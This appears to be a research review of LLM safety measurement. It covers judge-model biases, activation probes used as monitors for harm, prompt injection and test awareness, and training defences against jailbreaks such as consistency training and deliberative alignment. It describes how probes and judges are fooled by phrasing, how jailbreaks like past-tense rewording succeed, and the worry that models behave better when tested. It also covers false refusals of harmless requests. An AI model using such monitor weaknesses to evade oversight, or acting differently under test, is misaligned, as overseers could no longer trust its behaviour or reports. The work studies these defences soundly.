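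Zhou, Ye and colleagues cut GPT-4o-mini's error rate for the worst addition from 19.9% to 1.7% by changing the grading prompt. The new prompt told the model to ignore tone and framing and grade only whether specific, usable harmful content was present. The original prompt already included a similar warning among longer instructions, so the new prompt's brevity may have helped. All the chat models in this test were small or mid-sized, and the test did not include WildGuard or HarmBench's judge.

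Larger models also sometimes change their verdicts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on cases chosen to be uncertain. On average, each changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added a random string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments. A difference of a few points between two forms of request could therefore be noise, even with a strong judge.

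### What this means for refusal studies

A story request usually gets a story in reply, so a judge that is lenient towards stories will understate how often fiction draws out harmful content. The size of the bias follows from the formula for the measured rate given earlier, using the error rates that Eiras and colleagues found:

| Judge | Plain requests, true rate 20% | Story requests, true rate 20% | Story requests, true rate 30% |
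|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| WildGuard | 29% | 22% | 31% |

HarmBench's judge would make a model appear safer with stories than with plain requests even if the model gave harmful answers to stories 1.5 times as often. The replies in this dataset were hard to classify, and a judge would probably raise fewer false alarms about ordinary refusals. Even with no false alarms, a true harmful-answer rate of 20% would appear as about 18% for plain requests and 13% for stories.

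The small effects of role play in SORRY-Bench could hide a bias of this kind. Eiras and colleagues did not test SORRY-Bench's own judge, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

The gaps that Klerings and colleagues found between commands and conditionals are less likely to be distorted by the style of the replies, since neither form asks for a story and WildGuard was as accurate on lists as on the original replies. But WildGuard classifies a reply together with the request. As a prompt classifier, it flagged 54% of Karne's indirect requests and 99% of the blunt ones. If mild wording in a request also made WildGuard less likely to flag the reply, it would miss more harmful answers to conditionals than to commands, and the true gaps would be wider than the published ones.

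The hand check by Klerings and colleagues was too small to show whether the judge makes more mistakes on some forms than others. It covered 120 replies across eight forms, or about 15 per form, so a single mistake changes a form's error rate by about 7 percentage points. A study would need about 200 labelled harmless replies per form to have a good chance of distinguishing false alarm rates of 2% and 8%. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, came closer to an adequate check, though they compared languages rather than grammatical forms. Two people labelled 30 replies in each of ten languages and agreed with the judge on 93% to 97% of them overall, and two other judge models graded a further 9,450 replies.

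Researchers can test a judge more cheaply, without human labels, by giving it the same reply several times, each time with a different form of the request, and counting how often the verdict changes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* used this design to test the effect of added documents. Repeating the test with the eight grammatical forms would show whether the judge reacts to the form of the request.

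### Judges that ignore what should matter

Judges can also respond too little to changes in the definition of safety. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges would apply new definitions given to them. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even in a neutral question about where to find help. On 779 prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Leaving out the definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, so they were probably applying a standard learned in training.

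The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it was unrelated to what they had learned about safety. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified sports-related texts correctly. However, some misclassified 15% to 45% of texts that were safe under this rule but harmful in the ordinary sense.

Explaining unfamiliar recent slang and events in English prompts to the judges raised their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual prompts brought no consistent benefit, probably because the judges already knew most of them.

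These results make flip rates harder to use as a measure of quality. A judge that never changes its verdict would pass every rewording test, but it could not apply a policy that treats a fictional scene differently from a set of instructions. A fair test therefore needs both pairs in which the verdict should change and pairs in which it should stay the same.

The rigidity also seems to conflict with the success of the content-only grading prompt. One possible explanation is that with that prompt GPT-4o-mini was applying a standard it already had, whereas Alloula and colleagues asked judges to go against theirs. In support of this, the judges followed the new definitions more than twice as well when the researchers removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" and asked them to sort the same prompts into class 1 and class 2. Neutral labels could help an operator whose policy differs from the usual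 one, but Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead with false or irrelevant information.

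## Activation probes used as monitors

A probe needs very little extra computation because it reads activations that the model already computes when it processes a request, whereas a guard model has to process the whole text again. Google DeepMind now uses probes to detect cyber misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

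A probe can learn the same kinds of shortcuts from phrasing as a guard, even though its input is activations rather than words. Activations also carry information about phrasing, such as the tense of a sentence.

### How a linear probe learns

To train a linear probe, a developer collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs the model on them and records an activation x for each one. The probe has one weight for every number in x and calculates a score:

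s = w · x + b.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. The model itself stays the same. The monitor then flags any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold.

In an invented model, the activations contain only two numbers. The first, x₁, measures harm, and the second, x₂, measures how closely the phrasing resembles that of the harmful training prompts. All the harmful training prompts are at (1, 3) and all the harmless ones are at (0, 0). A support vector machine, a common way to train a linear classifier, puts the boundary as far as possible from both groups. The resulting score is s = x₁ + 3x₂ − 5, with a threshold of zero. Phrasing gets three times the weight of harm because the two groups differ three times as much in phrasing.

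| Prompt | Activation | Score | Score after adding matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar phrasing | (1, 3) | 5, flagged | 0.5, flagged |
| Harmless, unrelated phrasing | (0, 0) | −5, passed | −0.5, passed |
| Harmless, familiar phrasing | (0, 3) | 4, flagged | −0.5, passed |
| Harmful, new phrasing | (1, 0) | −4, passed | 0.5, flagged |

The probe is 100% accurate on the first two rows, which are like the prompts in its training data, and wrong on the other two. If the developer adds harmless prompts with the familiar phrasing to the training data, the probe becomes s = x₁ − 0.5, which is correct in all four rows.

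Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which makes it even easier to find a difference between two groups. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained probes on only 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, in models with activations of around 4,096 numbers. With so few prompts, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups that differ in meaning. The study therefore also trained "null probes" on pairs of neutral topics, such as food and technology, as a control. If these do equally well, the political probe's accuracy is not evidence of how safety training affected the model.

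According to *Excess Separability* (2026), researchers who study probes generally agree that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only in comparison with a stated control. One control assigns the labels at random to measure how much a probe can learn when the labels mean nothing. Another is a classifier that is given only the text.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the last layer's activation at the last token. They tested seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from published safety collections, and the harmless ones came from collections of ordinary instructions or factual questions. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

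They then trained probes to separate Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, from one of two harmful collections, and tested them on three collections that the probes had not seen. Each of these contains only one kind of prompt, so accuracy is the share of prompts that got the correct label. The table gives the range across the seven models:

| Test collection | Correct label | Trained on BeaverTailsEval | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
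|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmless | 79–88% | 89–95% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 11–31% | 0–8% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 12–43% | 0–15% |

The probes missed most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues also tested probes on the first and middle layers of three of the models, and these detected less than half of the AdvBench prompts in every case.

Grammatical mood may be part of the reason, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca contains many commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could have learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would then label AdvBench prompts harmless, because they are all commands. But the collections also differ in topic and vocabulary, and the probes may have labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless.

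Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. On familiar data, these were 84% to 100% accurate, and most exceeded 95%. A probe can therefore pass the usual test using only information that is plain from the text. These results don't prove that the probes relied on the same words, so the researchers tested it by changing the prompts.

### Harmful sentence patterns with harmless content

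GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". Across three models, four collections of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones, the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful, an accuracy of 8% to 37%.

Next, GPT-4o reworded some of the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure and instructional phrases. The probes then flagged far fewer. These figures are for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data:

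| Model | Collection | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and reworded prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 76% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 76% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 74% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 64% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that phrasing alone could trigger these probes, but some features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. Judging by the percentages, the researchers cleaned whole collections, including prompts used in training, so the probes had already been trained on many of the same sentence patterns with a "harmful" label. The researchers also told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model might treat such a phrase as a misspelling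 of the original.

Wang and colleagues also did not test harmful prompts reworded in the same way. If the probes had failed to flag those prompts, that would have meant they were responding almost entirely to phrasing, whereas flagging them would have meant they were responding to both harm and phrasing. The probes' poor results on unfamiliar collections suggest that harm alone was often not enough to trigger them.

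Alarming vocabulary also affected the probes. The XSTest collection includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was malicious, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but classifiers based on word counts also do well on datasets like these. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a harder test.

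### Does the choice of harmless examples explain the difference?

The centroid probe that Klerings and colleagues trained on commands stayed near 70% accuracy in all eight grammatical forms. It was less accurate on familiar data than the probes in *False Sense of Security*, but much more stable when the phrasing changed.

The harmless training data could explain both differences. Klerings and colleagues trained their probe on harmful and harmless commands from JailbreakBench about similar subjects, so neither grammatical mood nor broad topic could separate the groups. Wang and colleagues also used prompts from JailbreakBench, but paired them with harmless prompts from Alpaca or Dolly. Their probes were at least 98.6% accurate, probably because the two groups differed in many ways that were easier to detect.

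The two studies also trained their probes differently and changed different things at test time. Klerings and colleagues varied the grammatical form but kept the same benchmark, so their probe might also have failed on an unfamiliar collection of prompts. A direct test would be to train the same kind of probe twice on the same harmful requests, once with unrelated harmless prompts and once with closely matched ones.

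*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a similar test for a different harm, prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. A probe checks the agent's activations after the agent reads each item. Researchers usually train such probes on conversations that contain an attack. They label the moment just after the agent reads the injected text as a positive example and the other moments as negative ones.

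The positive moments also tend to come at particular points in a conversation and follow longer texts. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model or the words. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

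They then added matched negatives to the training data. For each attack there was a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injected text, and a "look-alike", a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added more ordinary moments and some attacks in plain text. The results below are medians for six models, in applications that the probes had seen in training:

| | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
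|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 79% | 91% | 95% |

The last two columns use the same kind of classifier, so the difference between them comes from the training data. False alarms also fell on the harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, although no probe was trained on them.

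Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to remove. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms from 57% to 22% on twins, but only from 96% to 89% on look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms from 96% to 12% on look-alikes and from 57% to 37% on twins. By the same logic, matching harmless prompts to harmful ones by topic would not stop a probe from using grammatical mood unless the two groups also had the same mix of moods.

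The benefit only partly carried over to new applications. False alarms stayed low, at 6% for twins and 10% for look-alikes. But at the default threshold, the new probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

Probes for harmful requests show a similar limit. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained four probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. On prompt types held out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless ones that sounded dangerous. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary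 instructions.

These probes had clearly learned something beyond vocabulary from matched examples, but they still responded partly to the appearance of harm. More varied training data may help more than additional similar examples. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), probes stop improving after enough similar data, but new kinds of data continue to help.

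### Probes that look for signs of a test

Researchers also use probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model that behaved better in tests than in ordinary use would make safety results misleading. A typical study trains a probe to separate benchmark questions from users' requests. But benchmark questions often have an exam format, such as four lettered answers, so the probe may be detecting only the format.

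Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing purpose with format. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and first lines from a dialogue benchmark served as test prompts in a casual form. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast and another on all four groups, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many prompts each probe labelled as tests:

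| Prompts | Source | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, exam format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, casual form | MuTual | 0% | 100% |
| User requests, casual form | ShareGPT | 0% | 0% |
| User requests, exam format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's labels depended almost entirely on the format. It labelled about 0% of users' requests as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the exam format. Length can't explain the result either, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups used in the usual training.

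Balanced training broke the link between format and label, but the second probe may have learned where the prompts came from instead of their purpose. Both groups of user requests come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and none of the test prompts do. The probe was also trained and evaluated on prompts from the same sources, so it could have done just as well by recognising the topics in ShareGPT, or by recognising DeepSeek-V3's style in exam-format prompts and treating it as a sign of ordinary use.

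The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. The first line of a casual dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a benchmark, so it seems unlikely that a probe could identify its purpose every time. Both probes also labelled every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although these collections exist for testing. This is weaker evidence, since many of the prompts could pass for real requests. Testing the balanced probe on exam questions, casual test prompts and rewritten user requests from entirely new sources would help settle the question.

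It is also debatable whether the first probe was wrong about the rewritten requests. A user's question with four lettered answers looks like a test, wherever it came from. The finding that such probes follow format still holds, but the "correct" label depends on the request's origin, which the text may no longer show.

Larger models might rely on different cues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to say whether a prompt came from a test and why. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% of those given by models with around 12 billion. A model's stated reasons may differ from what its activations represent, but the trend is a reason not to generalise from one 8-billion-parameter model.

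### How wording changes a probe's direction

Researchers can build a probe for evaluation awareness the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting the average activation for prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined how much the wording of these prompts matters.

Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then put the same tasks inside each of the 36 combinations. Probe directions built with the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built with different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees, even though the wordings expressed the same idea.

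The wording could even reverse the conclusion about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls as models grow, a question on which earlier studies disagreed. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, Noël found a positive correlation between size and probe score with 21 of the combinations and a negative one with 15. Changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. A correlation across four models is weak evidence about the effect of size, but each wording's trend largely held on separate halves of the test prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the reversal.

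Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between models. Noël used this kind of breakdown to estimate how reliably a study could compare models:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

Here M is the variance between models, W is the variance from models reacting differently to different wordings, and I is the variance from models reacting differently to different sets of test prompts. R is the remaining variance, k is the number of wordings and n is the number of sets of test prompts. With one wording and one set of prompts, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited sets of test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

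Noël recommends using many wordings and reporting the score for each one. Under more favourable assumptions about how much the models differ, about nine wordings would reach the conventional reliability of 0.80. Noël also recommends varying both sides of the contrast, stating technical choices such as which layers and tokens were used, and reporting the score of a direction with no relevant content, such as one built after swapping the labels at random. In a reanalysis of published results for four models, such directions reached 70% to 116% of the original scores.

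High scores are easy to get on the usual test data. A classifier that only counted words separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. It did equally well on the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used to study refusal. Careful wording of the training prompts doesn't solve this problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probes from 16 closely matched pairs of prompts, which announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. But the test compared users' conversations with a benchmark, so format and source could have contributed to the scores.

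Noël's main results concern small models and comparisons between them, while a monitor only has to work on one model. The dependence on wording still matters for monitors because developers build harm and refusal directions in the same way. Building a separate harm direction from each of the eight grammatical forms would show whether they all give roughly the same probe.

### Probes in deployed systems

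Developers of deployed monitors already use closely matched harmless examples. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini with "hard negatives", harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks. Experts selected and labelled the short ones, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. The probe the researchers selected for further study had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% on short hard negatives and 11.5% on longer hard-negative conversations. It missed 8.6% of short harmful requests.

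Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that classified the same text, missed the same share of short harmful requests as the probe. It also raised false alarms on 14.1% of the short hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look harmful, so both systems have difficulty with such requests. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the probe for clear cases and the language model for uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than either system alone, though the uncertainty was large.

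According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products to detect prompt injection. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), its researchers also tested a probe on its Claude Sonnet 4 model to detect harmful exchanges. They combined the probe with separate classifiers and set the system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats.

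More detailed labels can also remove the shortcut of judging harm by subject. If a whole conversation has one label, a harmless refusal counts as harmful whenever it follows a harmful request. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) labelled each request, action or explanation separately. A refusal then gives the probe a harmless training example on a harmful subject. Their probe detected 93.1% of the harmful parts of conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Both had thresholds that allowed alarms on at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set.

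The probe in that study is more elaborate than a linear probe, since it keeps a running memory of the conversation. It may also have had an advantage in the comparison. A language model labeled both the training and test data, so the probe could learn that model's standard of harm, including any mistakes.

A monitor with a good AUROC can still miss harmful cases when used as an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would follow injected instructions. But with a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. This can happen when a few harmless cases score so high that the threshold has to be above nearly all the harmful ones. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks, so a 5% rate per check becomes about a 40% chance of at least one false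 alarm over ten independent checks.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide differences between grammatical forms. Suppose 28% of harmless requests are commands, about the share in the ChatGPT conversations from 2025, and a monitor flags 1% of all harmless requests. The monitor could be flagging 3% of the commands and 0.2% of the other requests. As with judges, only separate error rates for each form would show this. The published tests of the Gemini probes separate prompts by length, number of turns and type of attack, but not by grammatical mood.

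## Training methods that aim at meaning

Adding reworded requests to the safety data, as in the retraining of Llama 3.1 8B, helps with the wordings developers think of. Klerings and colleagues doubt that it can be a general solution, because every dataset has biases. Other methods try to make a model's decision depend on a request's meaning, so that the decision also holds for wordings absent from the training data.

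### Stating the goal

The model should make the same correct decision about two versions of a request that ask for the same thing. If a change of form changes what the user wants, the decision may change too. For example, a model may refuse a command but answer the past-tense question with harmless history.

A consistency test checks only whether a model makes the same decision on different versions of a request. A model that refuses everything or answers everything would pass. So would a model that refused all requests about luggage and answered all others, including dangerous ones. The test therefore also needs to measure the compliance rate on harmful requests, the false refusal rate on harmless ones, and how often the model responds differently to two versions when their meanings call for it.

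### Two defences tested in eight forms

Klerings and colleagues tested two existing defences on their eight grammatical forms. The first teaches a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that begins to answer a harmful request tends to carry on. This defence adds training examples in which a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal.

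They thought this might also make refusal depend less on superficial cues such as grammar. But Gemma 2 9B's worst-form gap fell only from 25 points to 19. With 100 requests, each gap has a standard error of at least about 4 points, so the fall could be due to chance. The training varies where the refusal comes in the reply but doesn't vary how the user phrases the request.

The second defence, circuit breakers, acted mainly on commands. It also increased false refusals of the benchmark's harmless requests. The original evaluation had used ordinary chats, which are easier to tell apart from harmful requests.

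### Consistency training

Consistency training makes a model respond alike to several related prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the general form of the version that works on outputs. The developer picks one prompt as the reference and records the model's reply to it, y. Training then makes that reply more probable for every other version x by reducing

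loss = −Σ log P(y | x).

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each plain harmful request, which served as the reference, with the same request inside a jailbreak. The jailbreaks included role play, misleading text before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. They kept only the pairs in which the model had refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak version, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

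The filter is essential because, if the model had answered the plain request, the same loss would have taught it to answer every version. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model can become consistently unsafe in this way. The paper on rate matching also cites evidence that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

Irpan and colleagues also introduced a version that works on activations. It ignores the reply and reduces the average squared distance

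‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the original model. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every token was unstable.

They measured compliance on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests to which they added jailbreaks, and on a second set of harmful prompts. To check for false refusals, they used harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks in style, and XSTest. The table shows the share of prompts that each model answered:

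| Model | Harmful: before | After output training | After activation training | Harmless: before | After output training | After activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54% | 2% | 17% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 4% | 14% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89% | 34% | 72% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 11% | 56% | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 3% | 52% | 98% | 73% | 95% |

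Output training prevented far more harmful answers but also caused more false refusals. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 2% to 27%. If every unanswered harmful prompt counts as a refusal, the rates imply that the model became better at separating harmful from harmless prompts (d′ rose from about 1.6 to 2.5) and much more ready to refuse (the threshold, c, fell from about 1.3 to −0.6). The calculation is rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections.

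Every training example ended in a refusal, so the training didn't teach the models to answer harmless requests that are worded unusually. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such answers would solve the problem, but they left these examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from consistency itself. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was instead fine-tuned on replies from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, it answered 11% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones, a milder version of the same trade-off. Much of the effect may therefore come from just training the model on refusals of jailbreaks.

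A model can also behave consistently without representing the two versions alike. In a related experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B not to defer to users' wrong opinions, output training moved the activations for the two versions further apart.

Nobody appears to have applied these methods to grammatical form. Activation training would have few tokens to compare, because commands and questions end in different punctuation and share only the formatting tokens that follow. Those tokens may still be useful, since Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal there.

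Choosing the reference form would be harder. Gemma 2 2B refused harmful requests most reliably when they were phrased as commands, which favors the command as the reference. But training the model to treat conditionals like commands would roughly triple its false refusals on conditionals. A developer could use the command as the reference for harmful requests and a version that the model answers as the reference for harmless ones, but someone would then have to label each request as harmful or harmless. Past-tense questions that ask only for history would need their own training targets.

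### Reasoning over written rules

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its o-series models. The method teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Training begins with the supervised examples described earlier, in which the model has to recall a policy that no longer appears in the prompt, and continues with reinforcement learning. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) reports that the method made models more robust to jailbreaks, reduced false refusals and improved behaviour on prompts unlike the training data.

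The method could reduce sensitivity to form because a safety rule usually describes what a user may not obtain, not how the user asks for it. A model that restates a request in the rule's terms would discard the request's grammatical form. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* provides some support, finding that training directly on refusals makes models rely on superficial shortcuts, and that reasoning about guidelines for each request improves their response to unfamiliar attacks.

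However, the model first has to recognise that a rule applies. Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, which OpenAI trained in this way. They asked o3 twice for the same technical figures about fireworks material, stating the practical aim more openly in one version. The published excerpts of its reasoning show that o3 recalled the policy when the aim was more open, and it refused. It treated the other version as a calculation and answered in full. Both versions were commands, so grammatical mood does not explain the difference.

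The past-tense study comes closest to testing these methods by grammatical form. The two early o-series models it tested answered most of the past-tense questions. Rules against giving harmful instructions don't settle whether a question about the past is a request for instructions.

Later work on open models gives a mixed picture. *STAIR* (2025) compares two models before and after deliberative alignment. It scores their safety on plain harmful requests and on persuasive versions that misdescribe the situation, with higher scores being safer and 1 the highest shown:

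| Model | Plain, before | Plain, after | Persuasive, before | Persuasive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenO1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Both models became safer on both kinds of request, but they improved more on the plain ones, so the difference between the two kinds grew from 0.33 to 0.46 for OpenO1 and from 0.20 to 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. Testing only plain requests would have overstated how much safer the models had become.

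Other ways of training safety reasoning have done better. STAIR's own model, which also learned from a search over reasoning steps and from preference tuning, scored 1.00 on plain requests and about 0.96 on persuasive ones. A 2026 study by Zhexin Zhang and colleagues, cited by Latif and colleagues, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on improved examples of safety reasoning. The model's average compliance across plain, persuasive and automatically rewritten requests fell from 63.3% to 6.7%. The table's weak results for persuasion therefore don't reflect an inherent limit of safety reasoning.

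Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The small models learned to reason in the larger models' style but still gave some unsafe replies. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each request, many requests that had drawn an unsafe reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time.

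The activations for unsafe replies also stayed closer to the original model's, before the training. When Pathmanathan and Huang chose the reply whose activations differed most from the original model's, unsafe replies fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. They conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. The Llama 3.1 8B model trained without safety examples already answered far more conditionals than commands, so reasoning training might leave some of that difference in place. Pathmanathan and Huang did not vary grammatical form, however.

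### Rewarding the safety of the answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment but changes the decision that the model learns. In the supervised stage, the model chooses between a direct answer, general guidance that stays within the safety rules, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, graders score each reply for helpfulness h and safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

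r = h × s.

Suppose a user asks for a dangerous method. Invented scores for three possible replies show how the reward works:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete method | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with an explanation and safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A bare refusal earns little reward, so refusing everything is no longer the best strategy. Giving the complete method earns zero, whether the user asked with a command or a milder conditional. However, the model learns only from the requests in its training data. If nearly all of these were commands, the reward would rarely penalise a harmful answer to a conditional.

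Some sensitivity to wording is deliberate. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if it could otherwise provide the information. A stated intention is part of the content of a request, so this rule is compatible with the goal set out above.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. Safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety stayed similar on openly malicious prompts, although slightly more replies were unsafe when those prompts asked for help with wrongdoing. Safe replies to malicious prompts became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

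Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The rest were ties.

Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not explain all of the improvement.

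These results are broken down by the user's apparent intent and by subject, but not by grammatical form. Because the prompts came from real users, they probably included many questions and indirect requests, but an average could hide a weakness in any one form. Tests of later OpenAI models gave mixed results. GPT-5.1 did much worse on Said and Sani's requests about the past than on those about the present, whereas the rewordings in SORRY-Bench had little effect on GPT-5.5 on average. Neither test compared models with and without safe-completion training.

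### Teaching principles earlier

Klerings and colleagues suggest teaching safety before post-training, when a model may still generalise more broadly, or grounding safety in explicit values. They cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) by Li, Wichers and colleagues as an example, which aims to improve how later alignment training generalises. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training, and a model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave.

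A model that had already learned why harmful help is wrong might be less likely to learn the shortcut of refusing harmful requests only when they are phrased as commands. But it could learn to discuss the principle and still fail to apply it to unfamiliar wording, as o3 did with the policy on weapons.

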